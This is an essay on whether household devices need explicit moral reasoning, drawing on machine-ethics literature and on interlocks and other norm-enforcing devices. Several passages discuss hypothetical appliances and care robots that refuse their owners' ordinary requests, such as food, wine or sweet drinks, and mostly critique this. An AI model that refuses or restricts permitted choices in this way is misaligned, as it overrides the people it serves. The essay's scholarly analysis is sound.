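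A bigger problem is that the three cases show only that somebody has to make a moral choice, and the designers may already have made it. A robot on a riverbank could throw a lifebelt to anyone in the water, and a triage robot could follow the hospital's written protocol. Neither would need to represent a moral principle. Formosa and Ryan point out that a driver who must suddenly choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child will act on instinct, while a car could have time to take moral considerations into account. But the car's engineers had months to think about the same choice. Rosas would let the law settle such dilemmas and would build cars as implicit ethical agents that comply with it.

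Formosa and Ryan could answer that rules written in advance are too rigid. They discuss van Wynsberghe and Robbins's example of a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner. Her car's breathalyser won't let the engine start, and an ordinary car can't consider whether this is an emergency. They think an AMA that could try to judge the situation would be better. That may be so, but an emergency button that started the engine and alerted the police might help her just as much. Explicit moral reasoning has a clear advantage only when situations vary so much that neither a rule nor a simple override is enough. Formosa and Ryan's argument therefore depends partly on how broad the domain is, which is Rosas's criterion.

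Engineers can also make the domain smaller, which Robbins calls "envelopment" in a later paper. A dishwasher works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone, as a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink might. The equivalent for self-driving cars would be special zones with signs that a car could read in any weather, and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. Cars could also break down in front of one another inside the zone, or an animal could get in. They are probably right about cars, but envelopment works very well for most kitchen appliances.

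Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, answer each of the three cases. For the river, they suggest that people avoid standing between the robot and the water, or that engineers build a separate rescue robot. The first suggestion doesn't help someone who has slipped, although the second would. They say the other two cases will arise only if people allow them to, because the law could require a human to stay in charge, much as it forbids minors to buy guns. But a law can't give a driver more time to react. In practice, the requirement would ban driverless cars. A country could choose that, but it would have to weigh the moral decisions it avoided against the lives such cars might save.

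Moral reasoning can also make a machine less safe because it adds ethical rules that can be corrupted, which a lift-door sensor doesn't have. Winfield reports in the joint reply that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. Any robot can be hacked, but he thinks ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because corrupting their ethical rules is so dangerous.

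### Eight devices

The table applies each criterion to the same eight devices. The judgments are the author's own, and the philosophers who proposed the criteria might dispute some of them.

The toaster, smoke alarm and robot vacuum are ordinary models. The thermostat sets one temperature for three healthy flatmates who disagree. The pill dispenser decides when to tell a doctor that a patient has missed her tablets. The fridge belongs to a man with diabetes and can refuse to unlock a compartment of sweet drinks. The care robot spends the day with an old woman who lives alone, and the car has no driver.

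The columns ask, in order:

- whether the device has a moral role (van Wynsberghe and Robbins)
- whether its task requires moral agency in a person (Fossa)
- whether it has to deal with an open-ended domain (Rosas)
- whether its purpose calls for moral judgment (Neely)
- whether moral reasoning in it would be sensible (Poulsen)
- whether it faces one of the three cases (Formosa and Ryan)
- whether it faces one of them when no person can reasonably decide (Formosa and Ryan's full criterion)

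| Device | Role | Task | Domain | Purpose | Sensible | Three cases | No person can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Smoke alarm | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared thermostat | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Pill dispenser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Diabetic's fridge | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
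| Robot vacuum | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Care robot | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The toaster fails every test, as a defender of "some" needs it to. The care robot passes every test except Rosas's, where the result is unclear. The car does worse than its usual role in the debate suggests. It fails Rosas's test because he thinks the law can settle its dilemmas, and it seems to fail Poulsen's because, like the breathalyser, it may have to choose between two harms. Poulsen's criterion gives a stronger case for moral reasoning in the thermostat than in the car.

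Taken literally, Formosa and Ryan's criterion also covers several appliances. If a smoke alarm does nothing during a fire, people may die, and a sleeping family can't take over. Presumably Formosa and Ryan would not want to include the alarm. The criterion should therefore require a real conflict between moral considerations. There is none in the alarm's case, because it should always sound when there is smoke. The same requirement would exclude a robot vacuum that could recognise a collapsed owner and call an ambulance.

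The fridge is a harder case because it does face a conflict. Locking the compartment may protect the owner's health, but it overrides his choice of what to drink. Formosa and Ryan find the same conflict between safety and autonomy in the patient who refuses her medicine, so the fridge qualifies again under their three cases. The further condition seems to exclude it, because the fridge can ask the owner what he wants. But suppose his blood sugar drops dangerously low during the night. He may be too confused to explain that he needs something sweet quickly, and a fixed rule against sweet drinks could then kill him.

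The best solution is probably to remove the lock. The fridge had a moral choice to make only because someone gave it the power to refuse, and the owner loses very little without that power. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to withhold the moral role works well here, but less well for the care robot, which can't help someone all day without making choices that affect her dignity, privacy and health.

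Formosa and Ryan's cases all involve harm or safety, so a device that is merely unfair doesn't qualify. If a thermostat shared by three flatmates always follows the one who presses the button most often, the other two have a legitimate complaint. But the three of them can reach an agreement and set the thermostat to follow it.

A tighter criterion, assembled from these proposals, would be that a machine needs explicit moral reasoning only if all of the following are true:

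1. It faces choices in which moral considerations conflict.
2. Neither a rule written in advance nor a simple override gives acceptable results.
3. No suitable person can make the choice in time.
4. Taking the choice away from the machine would cost too much.

The smoke alarm fails the first condition. The thermostat fails the third, because the flatmates can decide, and the fridge fails the fourth. The pill dispenser probably fails the second, since the patient and her doctor can agree beforehand that it will report two missed doses in a row. The care robot plausibly meets all four. The car clearly meets the first and third, but it is unclear whether it meets the second. If a short list of legal rules dealt adequately with nearly all crashes, the car would not need moral reasoning, even though it is the standard example of a machine that does.

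### Whether the line has to be sharp

None of these conditions is exact, since people can disagree about what counts as an acceptable result or too high a cost. But as in the sorites paradox, a vague boundary can still separate clear cases.

A vague boundary may even be appropriate. If moral reasoning comes in degrees, designers can vary how much of it they build into each machine. The pill dispenser might need just enough to distinguish a patient who has forgotten her tablets from one who has refused them, while a care robot would need far more.

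The criteria in the table rank the devices differently, which is a more serious problem than vagueness. People who disagree about where baldness begins can still agree about which of two men has less hair. But Poulsen's test ranks the thermostat above the car, whereas Formosa and Ryan's ranks the car higher, and making either test more precise wouldn't reconcile them. A regulator deciding about the pill dispenser would first have to choose and defend a criterion.

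This disagreement matters less for answering the appliance argument, which is that the reasons for giving care robots moral reasoning apply equally to toasters. Under nearly every criterion, they don't. The one possible exception is Rosas's, which may exclude the care robot as well. The reply can therefore succeed without settling the cases in between, as long as at least one criterion is good.

### Lines drawn elsewhere

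Sison and Redín would draw the main line between human beings and machines, which puts the car on the same side as the toaster. One reason is that a machine can choose only the means to a goal fixed by its algorithm, while a moral agent also chooses ends. Another is that moral agency covers the whole of life. A chess program can be good at chess and nothing else, but on their view nobody can be a moral agent in only one domain. They also use Aristotle's distinction between production (*poiesis*) and action (*praxis*). We can judge a chair without knowing the carpenter's character, but an honest act helps make the person who does it honest. They regard what machines do as production, however good the result.

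This is a good argument against calling the car a moral agent in Aristotle's sense, but it doesn't show that moral reasoning, in the narrower sense of explicit agency, would be useless in the car. A triage nurse doesn't choose the hospital's aims, and she may be a selfish neighbour, yet her patients still benefit when she weighs their needs carefully. Sison and Redín's stronger practical point is that a machine, unlike a nurse, can't answer for a bad decision, so they ask what we gain by delegating decisions to one. A car may react in time when a person couldn't, but it is hard to think of anything we would gain with a fridge.

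Formosa and Ryan also doubted that the issue was pressing. In 2021 they noted that Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in self-driving cars, and cited a forecast that the change to such cars would take 30 years. By 2025, Reiter and colleagues were citing Waymo's cars as vehicles that must make real-time decisions in morally complex surroundings. This weakens the claim that market pressure was fading, but not the claim that people can still choose what to allow. Sison and Redín themselves recommend a measured approach guided by practical wisdom, which in practice is close to Formosa and Ryan's case-by-case method.

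Reiter and colleagues think AMAs may be best as tools that assist human moral reasoning, not as fully autonomous agents, because nobody has solved the problem of who is responsible for an AMA's decisions. Such a tool could be quite sophisticated, but a person would still make the decision, as with Corti. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept most of this, since the tool would not be an AMA by their definition. However, such a tool would not help with the emergency stop, when there is nobody to advise.

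They also come close to proposing the size of a machine's effects as a criterion. They write that the algorithms of Google, Facebook and X were not built to make moral decisions, but their consequences are profound enough to make AMAs to manage them worth considering. Whether size separates a social network from a toaster depends on what we count. A company that changes one setting in ten million thermostats may affect more people than any care robot, but the company, not any of the thermostats, has a moral choice to make.

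## Replies that accept moral appliances

Someone who accepts moral kettles doesn't need to draw a line between the kettle and the car. Daniel Kasenberg explores this position in *Moral Toasters and an Internet of Ethical Things*, giving enough detail about a toaster with moral reasoning for readers to judge whether it is absurd. Researchers have also built, simulated or designed a few household machines that follow moral rules. These examples make moral appliances look less ridiculous, although some do hardly any moral reasoning. The remaining objections mostly concern whether people would be better off with such devices.

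### Kasenberg's toaster

In AI, an agent needs sensors and actuators (parts that change something in the world), and an ordinary toaster has both. It detects whether the lever is down and how brown the owner wants the toast, and it can heat the slots and pop up the bread. Kasenberg adds a chip, an internet connection and a small camera or other sensor to identify the food. The toaster could then count calories, refuse to toast a fourth Pop-Tart and decide who may receive the data. It could also send its figures to a health app that gives diet advice, and limit its electricity use for the sake of the environment.

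Only some of these tasks need moral reasoning. Counting calories is arithmetic, and Kasenberg admits that an ordinary power-saving mode might be enough to manage electricity use. Refusing food and sharing data are harder because the considerations can conflict. Suppose a man has asked his toaster to help him lose weight and now wants a fourth Pop-Tart. Whatever the toaster does will go against one of his wishes. His doctor may also need figures that his insurer should not see. Even so, Kasenberg thinks separate algorithms for diet, privacy and power might be enough. He finds general ethical reasoning attractive only if we want the toaster to do all these things.

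### One program for many devices

An appliance's moral reasoning can take place outside the appliance. Kasenberg's "Internet of Ethical Things" is a single program on another computer that receives information from many appliances, works out what they ought to do and sends them instructions. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Ben Byford similarly proposes putting an AMA at the hub of a home's connected appliances, but only "if needed", to support the designers' safety rules. Instead of a single machine, the hub could be a group of programs that use a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain together).

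A hub needs fewer processors, but its greater advantage is that it has more information. A kettle can detect little more than that someone has switched it on at three in the morning. A program that also receives data from the cooker and the front door might work out that a man with dementia has left the gas on, or that a nurse has just come home from a late shift. It might be right to wake the man's daughter in the first case, but in the second there is no reason to do more than boil the water.

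The hub also changes the conclusion that van Wynsberghe and Robbins call untenable, that every harmful device must be an AMA. With a hub, the house contains only one AMA and the kettle is more like a part of it, just as a hospital can have one ethics committee without putting one on every ward. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but someone who thinks moral reasoning about kettles is pointless will still think so when the hub does the reasoning.

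Kasenberg also considers an extreme version, in which one agent controls all such objects in the world and balances the good of everyone who uses them. He calls this infeasible and probably undesirable, because it would give a single agent too much power, no matter how ethical it claimed to be.

He is cautious about the smaller versions too. He can imagine an engineer who feels obliged to turn as many objects as possible into explicit ethical agents, but he hasn't decided whether this would be a good idea. He claims only that it is neither incoherent nor absurd.

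### Vacuum cleaners and mowers that spare animals

An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up beetles along with the crumbs. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, describes a robot vacuum that spares some of them. While cleaning, it checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is. A cat isn't a problem because it is too big for the vacuum to suck up. For a ladybird, the robot stops and, if necessary, informs its owner.

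The robot recognises ladybirds with a colour sensor, software that looks for the spots and software that identifies the whole animal. Bendel wants all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. He annotates the decision tree with moral, economic or safety reasons for the options. The robot does suck up spiders, because some owners want it to, and Bendel concedes that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach.

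His students had not yet built the prototype when he wrote the paper. Electronic Specifier's *The latest prototypes for animal-friendly machines* reports a version that identifies ladybirds by their colouring and stops vacuuming until the insect has moved on. In 2019 and 2020, another group of his students built a robot lawnmower that stops for hedgehogs. Robophilosophy's *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* explains that commercial robot mowers repeatedly kill young hedgehogs in the dark. Their prototype mower finds warm objects with a thermal camera, then examines them with image recognition. After training on hundreds of photographs, it could identify a hedgehog "quite accurately".

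Few people would call the mower absurd, but neither it nor LADYBIRD is a very good example of an explicit ethical agent. The mower simply stops, without weighing the hedgehog's life against the state of the lawn. LADYBIRD's notes are for its developers, and the robot would behave the same way if someone deleted them. Both machines serve a moral aim that their designers reasoned about, but a defender of moral appliances needs a machine that does some of the reasoning itself.

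Bendel's "morality menu" lets a machine's owner switch individual moral rules on or off. According to Robophilosophy's *The Birth of the Morality Menu*, the rules are listed on a display, each with its own slider. Bendel designed one menu for LADYBIRD and another for a voice assistant. Three students then implemented a menu with nine rules for a chatbot called MOBO. According to Robophilosophy's *Development of a Morality Menu*, the aim is for the machine to behave just as its owner would. MOBO shows that such a menu can work, but the machine doesn't judge whether its owner has chosen good rules.

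### A vacuum cleaner with conflicting norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, programmed a simulated vacuum cleaner to decide which norms to break when it can't obey all of them. They gave it up to four norms and assigned each a weight:

- keep every room clean (1)
- don't talk to people while they are speaking (5)
- don't get damaged (200)
- don't injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000)

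At each step the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm costs its weight, with later costs counting slightly less:

total cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t), with γ = 0.99

The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost. The table shows the main choices in three of the four scenarios.

| Situation | Option | Expected cost |
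|---|---|---|
| A puddle that could damage the robot | Vacuum it | 200 |
| | Wait for it to evaporate | 2.97 |
| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn anyone | Leave it for even one step | At least 5,001 |
| | Vacuum it and suffer damage | 200 |
| Broken glass, and a person on the phone in the next room | Vacuum it and suffer damage | 200 |
| | Interrupt the call and leave the glass | 103.96 |

The puddle takes three steps to evaporate, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98. The figure of 5,001 is 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 × 0.125, where 0.125 is the chance that the person walks in. In the phone scenario, the person has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrives one step later, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for leaving the room dirty forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

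The robot chooses the option with the lowest penalty each time. The first two choices are sensible, but in the third it leaves broken glass on the floor permanently, which most owners would not want. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for interrupting the call and leaving the glass would be about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that whether future wrongs should count for less is debatable.

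This vacuum cleaner is a better example of an explicit ethical agent than LADYBIRD because it represents its norms and uses them to choose, and changing a single weight can change what it does. But it existed only in a two-room simulation, and Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights themselves and assumed that the robot knew all the relevant probabilities. Their method also becomes impractical as the number of norms grows, because n norms can be kept or suspended in 2ⁿ ways at each step, which is 16 for four norms and more than a billion for thirty.

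### The Jiminy house

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a house with internal cameras and an air-quality monitor. One day it detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possessing the drug is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The program contains a stand-in for each "stakeholder" (the family, the manufacturer and the law) and constructs arguments from their norms:

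- Parents: our child has behaved badly, so we should know about it, and then there is no need for the police.
- Child: if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, the rule that makes smoking it illegal does not apply.
- Manufacturer: we should treat our customers well and not report them unless the law requires it.
- Law: a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the police should know.

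An observation that the child is smoking for fun defeats the medical argument. The law's argument still conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer. This leaves two consistent positions, one for calling the police and one against. The program chooses between them by comparing the values behind each. In the example, legality ranks first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health.

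Under the rule that Liao and colleagues call "democratic", one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value at least as important. Only the position in favour of calling the police includes legality, so it wins. Under their "elitist" rule, one set is at least as good as another if every value in it is at least as important as some value in the other. Both sets include health, the least important value, so the positions tie.

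The decision therefore depends on choices that somebody makes before the house detects anything. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would not call the police under the democratic rule. Liao and colleagues suggest that the user could be free to set the order for a system that isn't safety-critical. Many parents would presumably rank legality lower.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) relies less on ranking. Its program first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter, then tries combining the stakeholders' norms, and only as a last resort applies rules about whose view has priority in that context. Often the stakeholders already agree. If a hospital's system detects ordinary smoke and everyone's norms favour the fire alarm, Jiminy recommends the alarm. The program uses stand-ins because it may have to decide in real time, with no chance to ask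 the stakeholders themselves, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains.

The 2018 paper presents a design with a worked example. It assumes that the house can turn sensor data into statements such as "a child is smoking marijuana", and leaves open how families and manufacturers should write down their norms. It shows that a domestic system could face a real moral conflict and explain its decision, but the conflict in the example arises only because the house monitors a teenager's bedroom.

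### Cost and security

Cost is a much better objection to a moral kettle than to a moral vacuum cleaner. A kettle would need new sensors, but Bendel notes that cameras and ultrasound sensors are more or less standard in robot vacuums. Software that recognises what the robot is about to suck up could also protect jewellery and money, so saving ladybirds need not be the only reason for the expense. Kasenberg expects that even people who want moral reasoning in as many objects as possible will concentrate on robots, which can affect the world more and are more likely to work among people.

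A hub is cheaper than a separate AMA for every device, but it is also a more attractive target for hackers. Someone who broke into it could learn when the family was out and perhaps unlock the door or turn on the oven. One reply is that connected appliances already have this problem, and that a computer in the house may be safer than a distant server. However, this reply doesn't apply to families that would otherwise have kept their appliances offline.

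A better reply uses Adam Poulsen's rule that safety features take precedence over a machine's ethical decisions. A kettle's cut-out could be a physical switch that no instruction from the hub can override. A hacker could then still turn the kettle on, but could not start a fire by boiling it dry. Physical safeguards can't protect information in the same way, because the hub needs the information to reason with. The best protection is to collect less information, but this also gives the hub less to reason with.

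### Whose ethics

Critics often say that a moral machine would need an ethical theory that everyone accepts. Bendel replies that in many home and garden situations, only the owner's morality counts. Someone who wants to spare ladybirds can buy a vacuum that spares them, much as someone else buys fair-trade coffee. Manufacturers can sell different models, so buyers don't have to agree on how to treat insects.

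This reply is convincing in the case of ladybirds, but less so when a decision affects other people, as most household decisions do. In the Jiminy house, the parents and the teenager disagree, and a system that adopted the owners' morality would settle the dispute in favour of whoever paid for the house. Visitors and neighbours have no access to the menu.

The owner's morality is also a poor choice if the machine is supposed to prevent immoral use. In *Robot & Frank*, the owner is a retired burglar. If his robot had a morality menu with a rule against helping with theft, Frank could switch that rule off. Defenders of moral appliances can't answer "whose ethics?" with "the owner's" and also promise that the appliance will stop the owner from doing wrong. They could make some rules compulsory, but then someone else has to choose them.

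Kasenberg sees problems with taking a machine's ethics from either its user or its designer. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek suggests that designers use a democratic process that includes everyone the technology could affect. Kasenberg doubts that this is a complete solution, partly because it is unclear how to make sure everyone's views count if the machine later learns new norms. Two designers, Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini, tried a similar approach. Vice's *A Fat Man and a Skinny Man Are in a Room* describes how they built a small robot fan that uses crowdsourced morals to decide where to point itself. Strangers may be impartial about who should get the breeze, but they don't know relevant facts about the people in the room, such as that one has a fever.

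Liao and colleagues think certification authorities could eventually supply the relevant values and priorities when they approve a system for sale. They also point out that the order in which parties contribute may be unfair. If the manufacturer and the legal system submit their norms first, a user who can read them may be able to write norms that defeat both.

### Freedom to choose badly

Besides worrying about people's freedom, van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that what counts as misuse is often unclear without context. Their examples include the burglary in *Robot & Frank* and an elderly person's fourth glass of wine. Burglary harms other people, and Frank has no right to a robot's help with it, whereas the wine mainly affects the drinker. A robot could consistently refuse to help Frank and still bring the wine.

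The right response depends on context in both cases. A man who asks his robot to open a locked door may be a burglar, or he may have lost his keys. The fourth glass may be harmless on a birthday but dangerous with a new prescription. A robot therefore has reason to consider the situation before it refuses, but it can be expected to make mistakes, since it may not have information about the birthday or the prescription.

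Kasenberg accepts that people's freedom to choose right or wrong is important, and replies that explicit ethical agents should therefore take it into account. A reasoning machine might be able to do this, but a fixed rule against a fourth glass of wine can't. He doesn't say how much weight freedom should have against other concerns, and the right answer in the wine example depends on that weight.

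How much a refusal restricts someone also depends on what else they can do. If the toaster rejects a Pop-Tart, its owner can grill it or eat it cold. A man who can't get out of bed can't fetch his own wine, so the robot's refusal is effectively a ban. This is awkward for machine ethicists, because caring for dependent people is one of their main reasons for wanting moral machines, and refusals are most coercive in that setting.

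However, a robot could do something between obeying and refusing, such as mentioning that alcohol reacts badly with the man's tablets and then bringing the glass. Even advice can become intrusive. According to Misselhorn, the moral decisions a care system would face include how often and how obtrusively to remind someone to eat, drink or take medicine.

Poulsen reports that in a study with 102 participants, a care robot that aimed to respect each user's values proved acceptable and usable. This is encouraging, but a robot that adapts to people's values will mostly do what they want, so a robot that refused them would be a harder test. The loss of freedom comes from the power to refuse rather than from moral reasoning, since interlocks and speed limiters restrict people without reasoning.

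### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of "moral deskilling", meaning that people may lose their ability to make moral decisions if machines make those decisions for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins connect this to Aristotle's view that people gain moral understanding through practice and need it for a good life. On this view, leaving moral decisions to a machine could be bad for us even if the machine were always right.

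Appliances may matter more here than driverless cars, even though the decisions are so small. Few drivers ever have to choose whom to hit, so a car that makes the choice for them deprives them of almost no practice. But people decide every day whether to eat another Pop-Tart or turn down the heating for a flatmate's sake. If moderation and consideration are habits, people probably form them through small decisions like these.

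The effect should depend on how much the device leaves its user to decide. If the Jiminy house alerts only the parents, they still have to decide how to talk to their child and whether to punish him. If it calls the police, it takes much of that decision away from them. Advice might even improve people's judgment if it came with reasons. Jiminy can explain that it accepted one argument because the arguments against it failed, but a parent would learn more from knowing why legality outranked autonomy.

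Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say only that deskilling could happen, and Kasenberg considers the worry valid. To confirm that it happens, researchers would have to find out how people behave without the device, for example at a friend's house. A man whose toaster limits him to three Pop-Tarts may eat less at home while becoming worse at stopping without the toaster's help.

### A toaster that never intervenes

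Kasenberg's reply about freedom raises a further problem, which he mentions but does not solve. If a moral toaster respects its owner's freedom, it may decide never to intervene, and then giving it moral reasoning looks like a waste. In steps:

1. A good moral toaster respects its owner's freedom.
2. Almost everything people do with a toaster is their own business.
3. So a good moral toaster will almost never intervene.
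4. An ordinary toaster never intervenes either.
5. So moral reasoning in a toaster makes almost no difference.

"Almost no difference" can still be worth paying for. Let p be the proportion of uses in which the reasoning changes what the toaster does, b the average benefit of such a change, and c the cost of the reasoning per use, including any loss of privacy. Then

value of the reasoning per use = p × b − c

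If p is zero, the owner pays c for nothing. Suppose instead that the reasoning changes what the toaster does once in 700 uses. If the change saves the owner £70 worth of trouble, the reasoning must cost less than 10p per use to be worthwhile. If it prevents an allergic reaction that a guest would pay £7,000 to avoid, the limit is £10 per use. A wrong refusal makes b smaller and may make it negative.

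More basically, even a valuable intervention may not require reasoning. A toaster that never shares data may protect its owner very well if the manufacturer would otherwise have sold the data, but an engineer can get the same result by leaving out the function that shares it. Reasoning is wasted if the machine should always intervene or always leave people alone. It is useful only when similar requests call for different responses and no simple rule can tell the cases apart. A five-year-old and an adult who both ask for boiling water should get different responses, but a child lock already deals with many cases of that sort.

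The argument also requires that the device leave people alone unless it has a reason to intervene, but some devices restrict people by default. Poulsen's wheelchair normally steers itself, so when it lets an impatient user take over, respect for freedom changes what the machine does. The same could be true of a locked medicine cabinet that opened for a patient who had a good reason to want an extra dose. A toaster already toasts whatever its owner puts in, so it has no restriction that respect for freedom could remove.

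A toaster that reasons but never acts may even be worse than an ordinary one. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. If an ordinary toaster heats nut bread for a child with an allergy, nobody blames the toaster. If a moral toaster recognised both the bread and the child and decided not to interfere, the parents would want to know why its manufacturer had allowed this. People expect help from a machine that can recognise the danger, and a toaster that never intervenes can't provide it.

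The hub is harder to dismiss as wasteful because it has more information and controls more devices, so the right response is more likely to vary. It could let the nurse make her tea, and it could wake the daughter of the man who left the gas on. But the family would have to accept monitoring throughout the house to get this benefit. That might be reasonable for a man with dementia who wants to keep living at home, but much less so for three healthy flatmates.

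## Everyday devices that enforce norms without moral reasoning

Most devices that make people behave well do no moral reasoning. A supermarket trolley keeps the shopper's coin until he returns it, and a speed bump slows drivers who aren't thinking about the children on the street. On Moor's scale these are implicit ethical agents at most. If a moral toaster is objectionable because it would interfere with people's choices, some devices that can't reason should be objectionable too, and people have sometimes objected to them for that reason. In 1974 the United States Congress put an end to a device that kept cars from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Yet American courts now routinely order drunk drivers to fit a more intrusive device, with much less protest.

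### Latour on doors and seat belts

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, argues that sociologists who wonder what holds society together overlook how much objects contribute. One of his examples is a door in Paris that visitors leave open in winter. The people inside could try to train every visitor to close it, or they could hire a porter, who might fall asleep. They could also fit a spring to close it. Latour calls handing over such a task "delegation", whether to a person or a thing.

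A spring closes the door every time, but the door slams in the faces of visitors who don't expect it. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but the door then needs a hard push, which Latour's grandmother and small nephews couldn't manage, and it is a nuisance to anyone carrying furniture. Latour calls the behaviour a device requires of its users "prescription", and regards it as the moral side of mechanisms.

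Latour's other main example is his car, which flashes a light and then sounds an alarm if he drives without a seat belt. One morning he held out for twenty seconds before fastening it. He imagines an engineer who connects the belt to the ignition, a mechanic who disconnects it for an annoyed owner, and finally a belt that straps the driver in when he shuts the door. Latour asks whether the morality is in the driver or in the car, and answers that the driver, the car, the engineers and the police produce the good behaviour together.

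He also writes that "no human is as relentlessly moral as a machine", but that relentlessness is not clearly a virtue. A porter would have held the door for the grandmother, whereas the door closer treats everyone alike, so its users have to deal with whatever its designers forgot.

### Achterhuis, Verbeek and the charge of technocracy

The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis turned Latour's observation into a recommendation. In a 1995 essay whose title means "The moralisation of devices", he complained that reformers put too much effort into moralising people, who can't think about the environment every time they turn on a tap. A water-saving shower head saves water even if its users never think about it, and a ticket barrier prevents fare-dodging without appealing to passengers' honesty.

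Critics objected that this would take away people's freedom. A passenger who pays only because the barrier won't open otherwise hasn't done anything honest, and in a world full of barriers people would rarely have occasion to be honest. They also accused him of technocracy, because engineers would settle questions that citizens ought to settle through politics.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, another Dutch philosopher, answers both charges in his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011). He points out that laws also restrict freedom, and hardly anyone thinks the law against murder insults human dignity. He also argues that designers could not stay neutral if they tried. For example, an ultrasound scan presents a foetus as a possible patient and makes its parents responsible for a decision that earlier parents never faced, although nobody designed the scanner to do this. Since designers will influence people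 anyway, Verbeek thinks they should do it deliberately and carefully.

The second point shows only that every design has some influence, which doesn't justify any particular amount of it. All parents influence their children, but that doesn't justify locking them in. The comparison with law is also imperfect. Someone who breaks a law can explain to a court why he had to, but he can't explain himself to a ticket barrier, although being stopped by one doesn't give him a criminal record.

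Verbeek answers the charge of technocracy by proposing democratic design, and adds that designers should try to foresee how a product will change people's behaviour. The worry in *Moral Toasters and an Internet of Ethical Things* about machines that later learn new norms doesn't apply to a ticket barrier, because it will go on enforcing the rule that people agreed to. Democratic design is still a problem for people who lose the vote or whom nobody thought to invite. Cars are a good test of this approach, since legislatures have argued about devices in cars for half a century.

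### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The United States had already required the ignition sensor that Latour imagined. From August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars, required an interlock in new cars that lacked automatic protection such as airbags. Sensors in the front seats detected a person's weight, and the engine wouldn't start until that person had buckled up. Some carmakers had favoured the interlock to delay airbags.

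Surveys at the time suggest that belt use rose from under a third of drivers to about half or a little more, which would have saved many lives. But the sensors couldn't tell a passenger from a dog or a heavy bag, so an owner might have to strap in the groceries before driving home. Many owners disconnected the system, as Latour's imaginary mechanic did. Cars often had an emergency bypass switch, but it was under the bonnet and worked for only one start.

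In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that barred NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Congress dropped the limit on buzzers in 2012 but kept the ban on requiring interlocks.

Americans' resentment at being forced to do something for their own good can't fully explain the interlock's failure. Belt laws are paternalistic too, yet ten years later New York made it an offence not to wear a belt, nearly every other state followed, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear one. Unlike the interlock, a belt law doesn't physically prevent a driver from moving the car a few yards or escaping a fire without a belt. The interlock could also mistake a dog for a passenger, an error a police officer wouldn't make. It combined paternalism with frequent errors and a poor override, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered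 most.

### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester that stops a car from starting if the driver's reading is too high. It also requires further samples during the journey, to catch a driver who had a sober friend blow first. Courts and licensing authorities impose it mainly on people convicted of drunk driving, often as a condition of letting them drive again.

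It works well while it is in the car. In a randomised trial in Maryland, Kenneth Beck and colleagues (1999) assigned nearly 1,400 drivers with several alcohol offences either to an interlock programme or to the usual treatment. During the first year, those in the programme were little more than a third as likely to commit another alcohol-related traffic violation. A Cochrane review by Charlene Willis and colleagues (2004) gives the result as a relative risk:

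relative risk = risk with the interlock / risk without it = 0.36

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.63. Randy Elder and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies and found a median fall of 67% in re-arrests. Most of those studies were not randomised, so part of the difference could come from more careful drivers choosing the interlock, but the Maryland trial avoids this problem and found an effect of about the same size.

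Neither review found good evidence that the benefit lasts after the interlock is removed. In the studies that Elder and colleagues examined, drivers then reoffended at about the same rate as comparable offenders who had never had one. This suggests that enforced sobriety neither weakened drivers' self-control, as the worry about deskilling would imply, nor taught them a lasting habit. A Florida programme that required treatment for offenders who kept failing their breath tests did have a longer effect. Robert Voas and colleagues (2016) found that these offenders reoffended about a third less often after removal than similar offenders without the treatment.

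The interlock also restricts freedom less than it appears to, because many of these drivers would otherwise have no licence. With it, they can drive to work as long as they are sober. A court has usually considered each case, so the complaint that engineers are making political decisions is weak here.

### Speed assistance in the European Union

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which has been compulsory for newly launched models since July 2022. The system determines the speed limit using a camera that reads road signs, usually together with a digital map. If the driver exceeds the limit, it sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against the accelerator or gently slows the car, depending on the manufacturer. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time the car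 is started.
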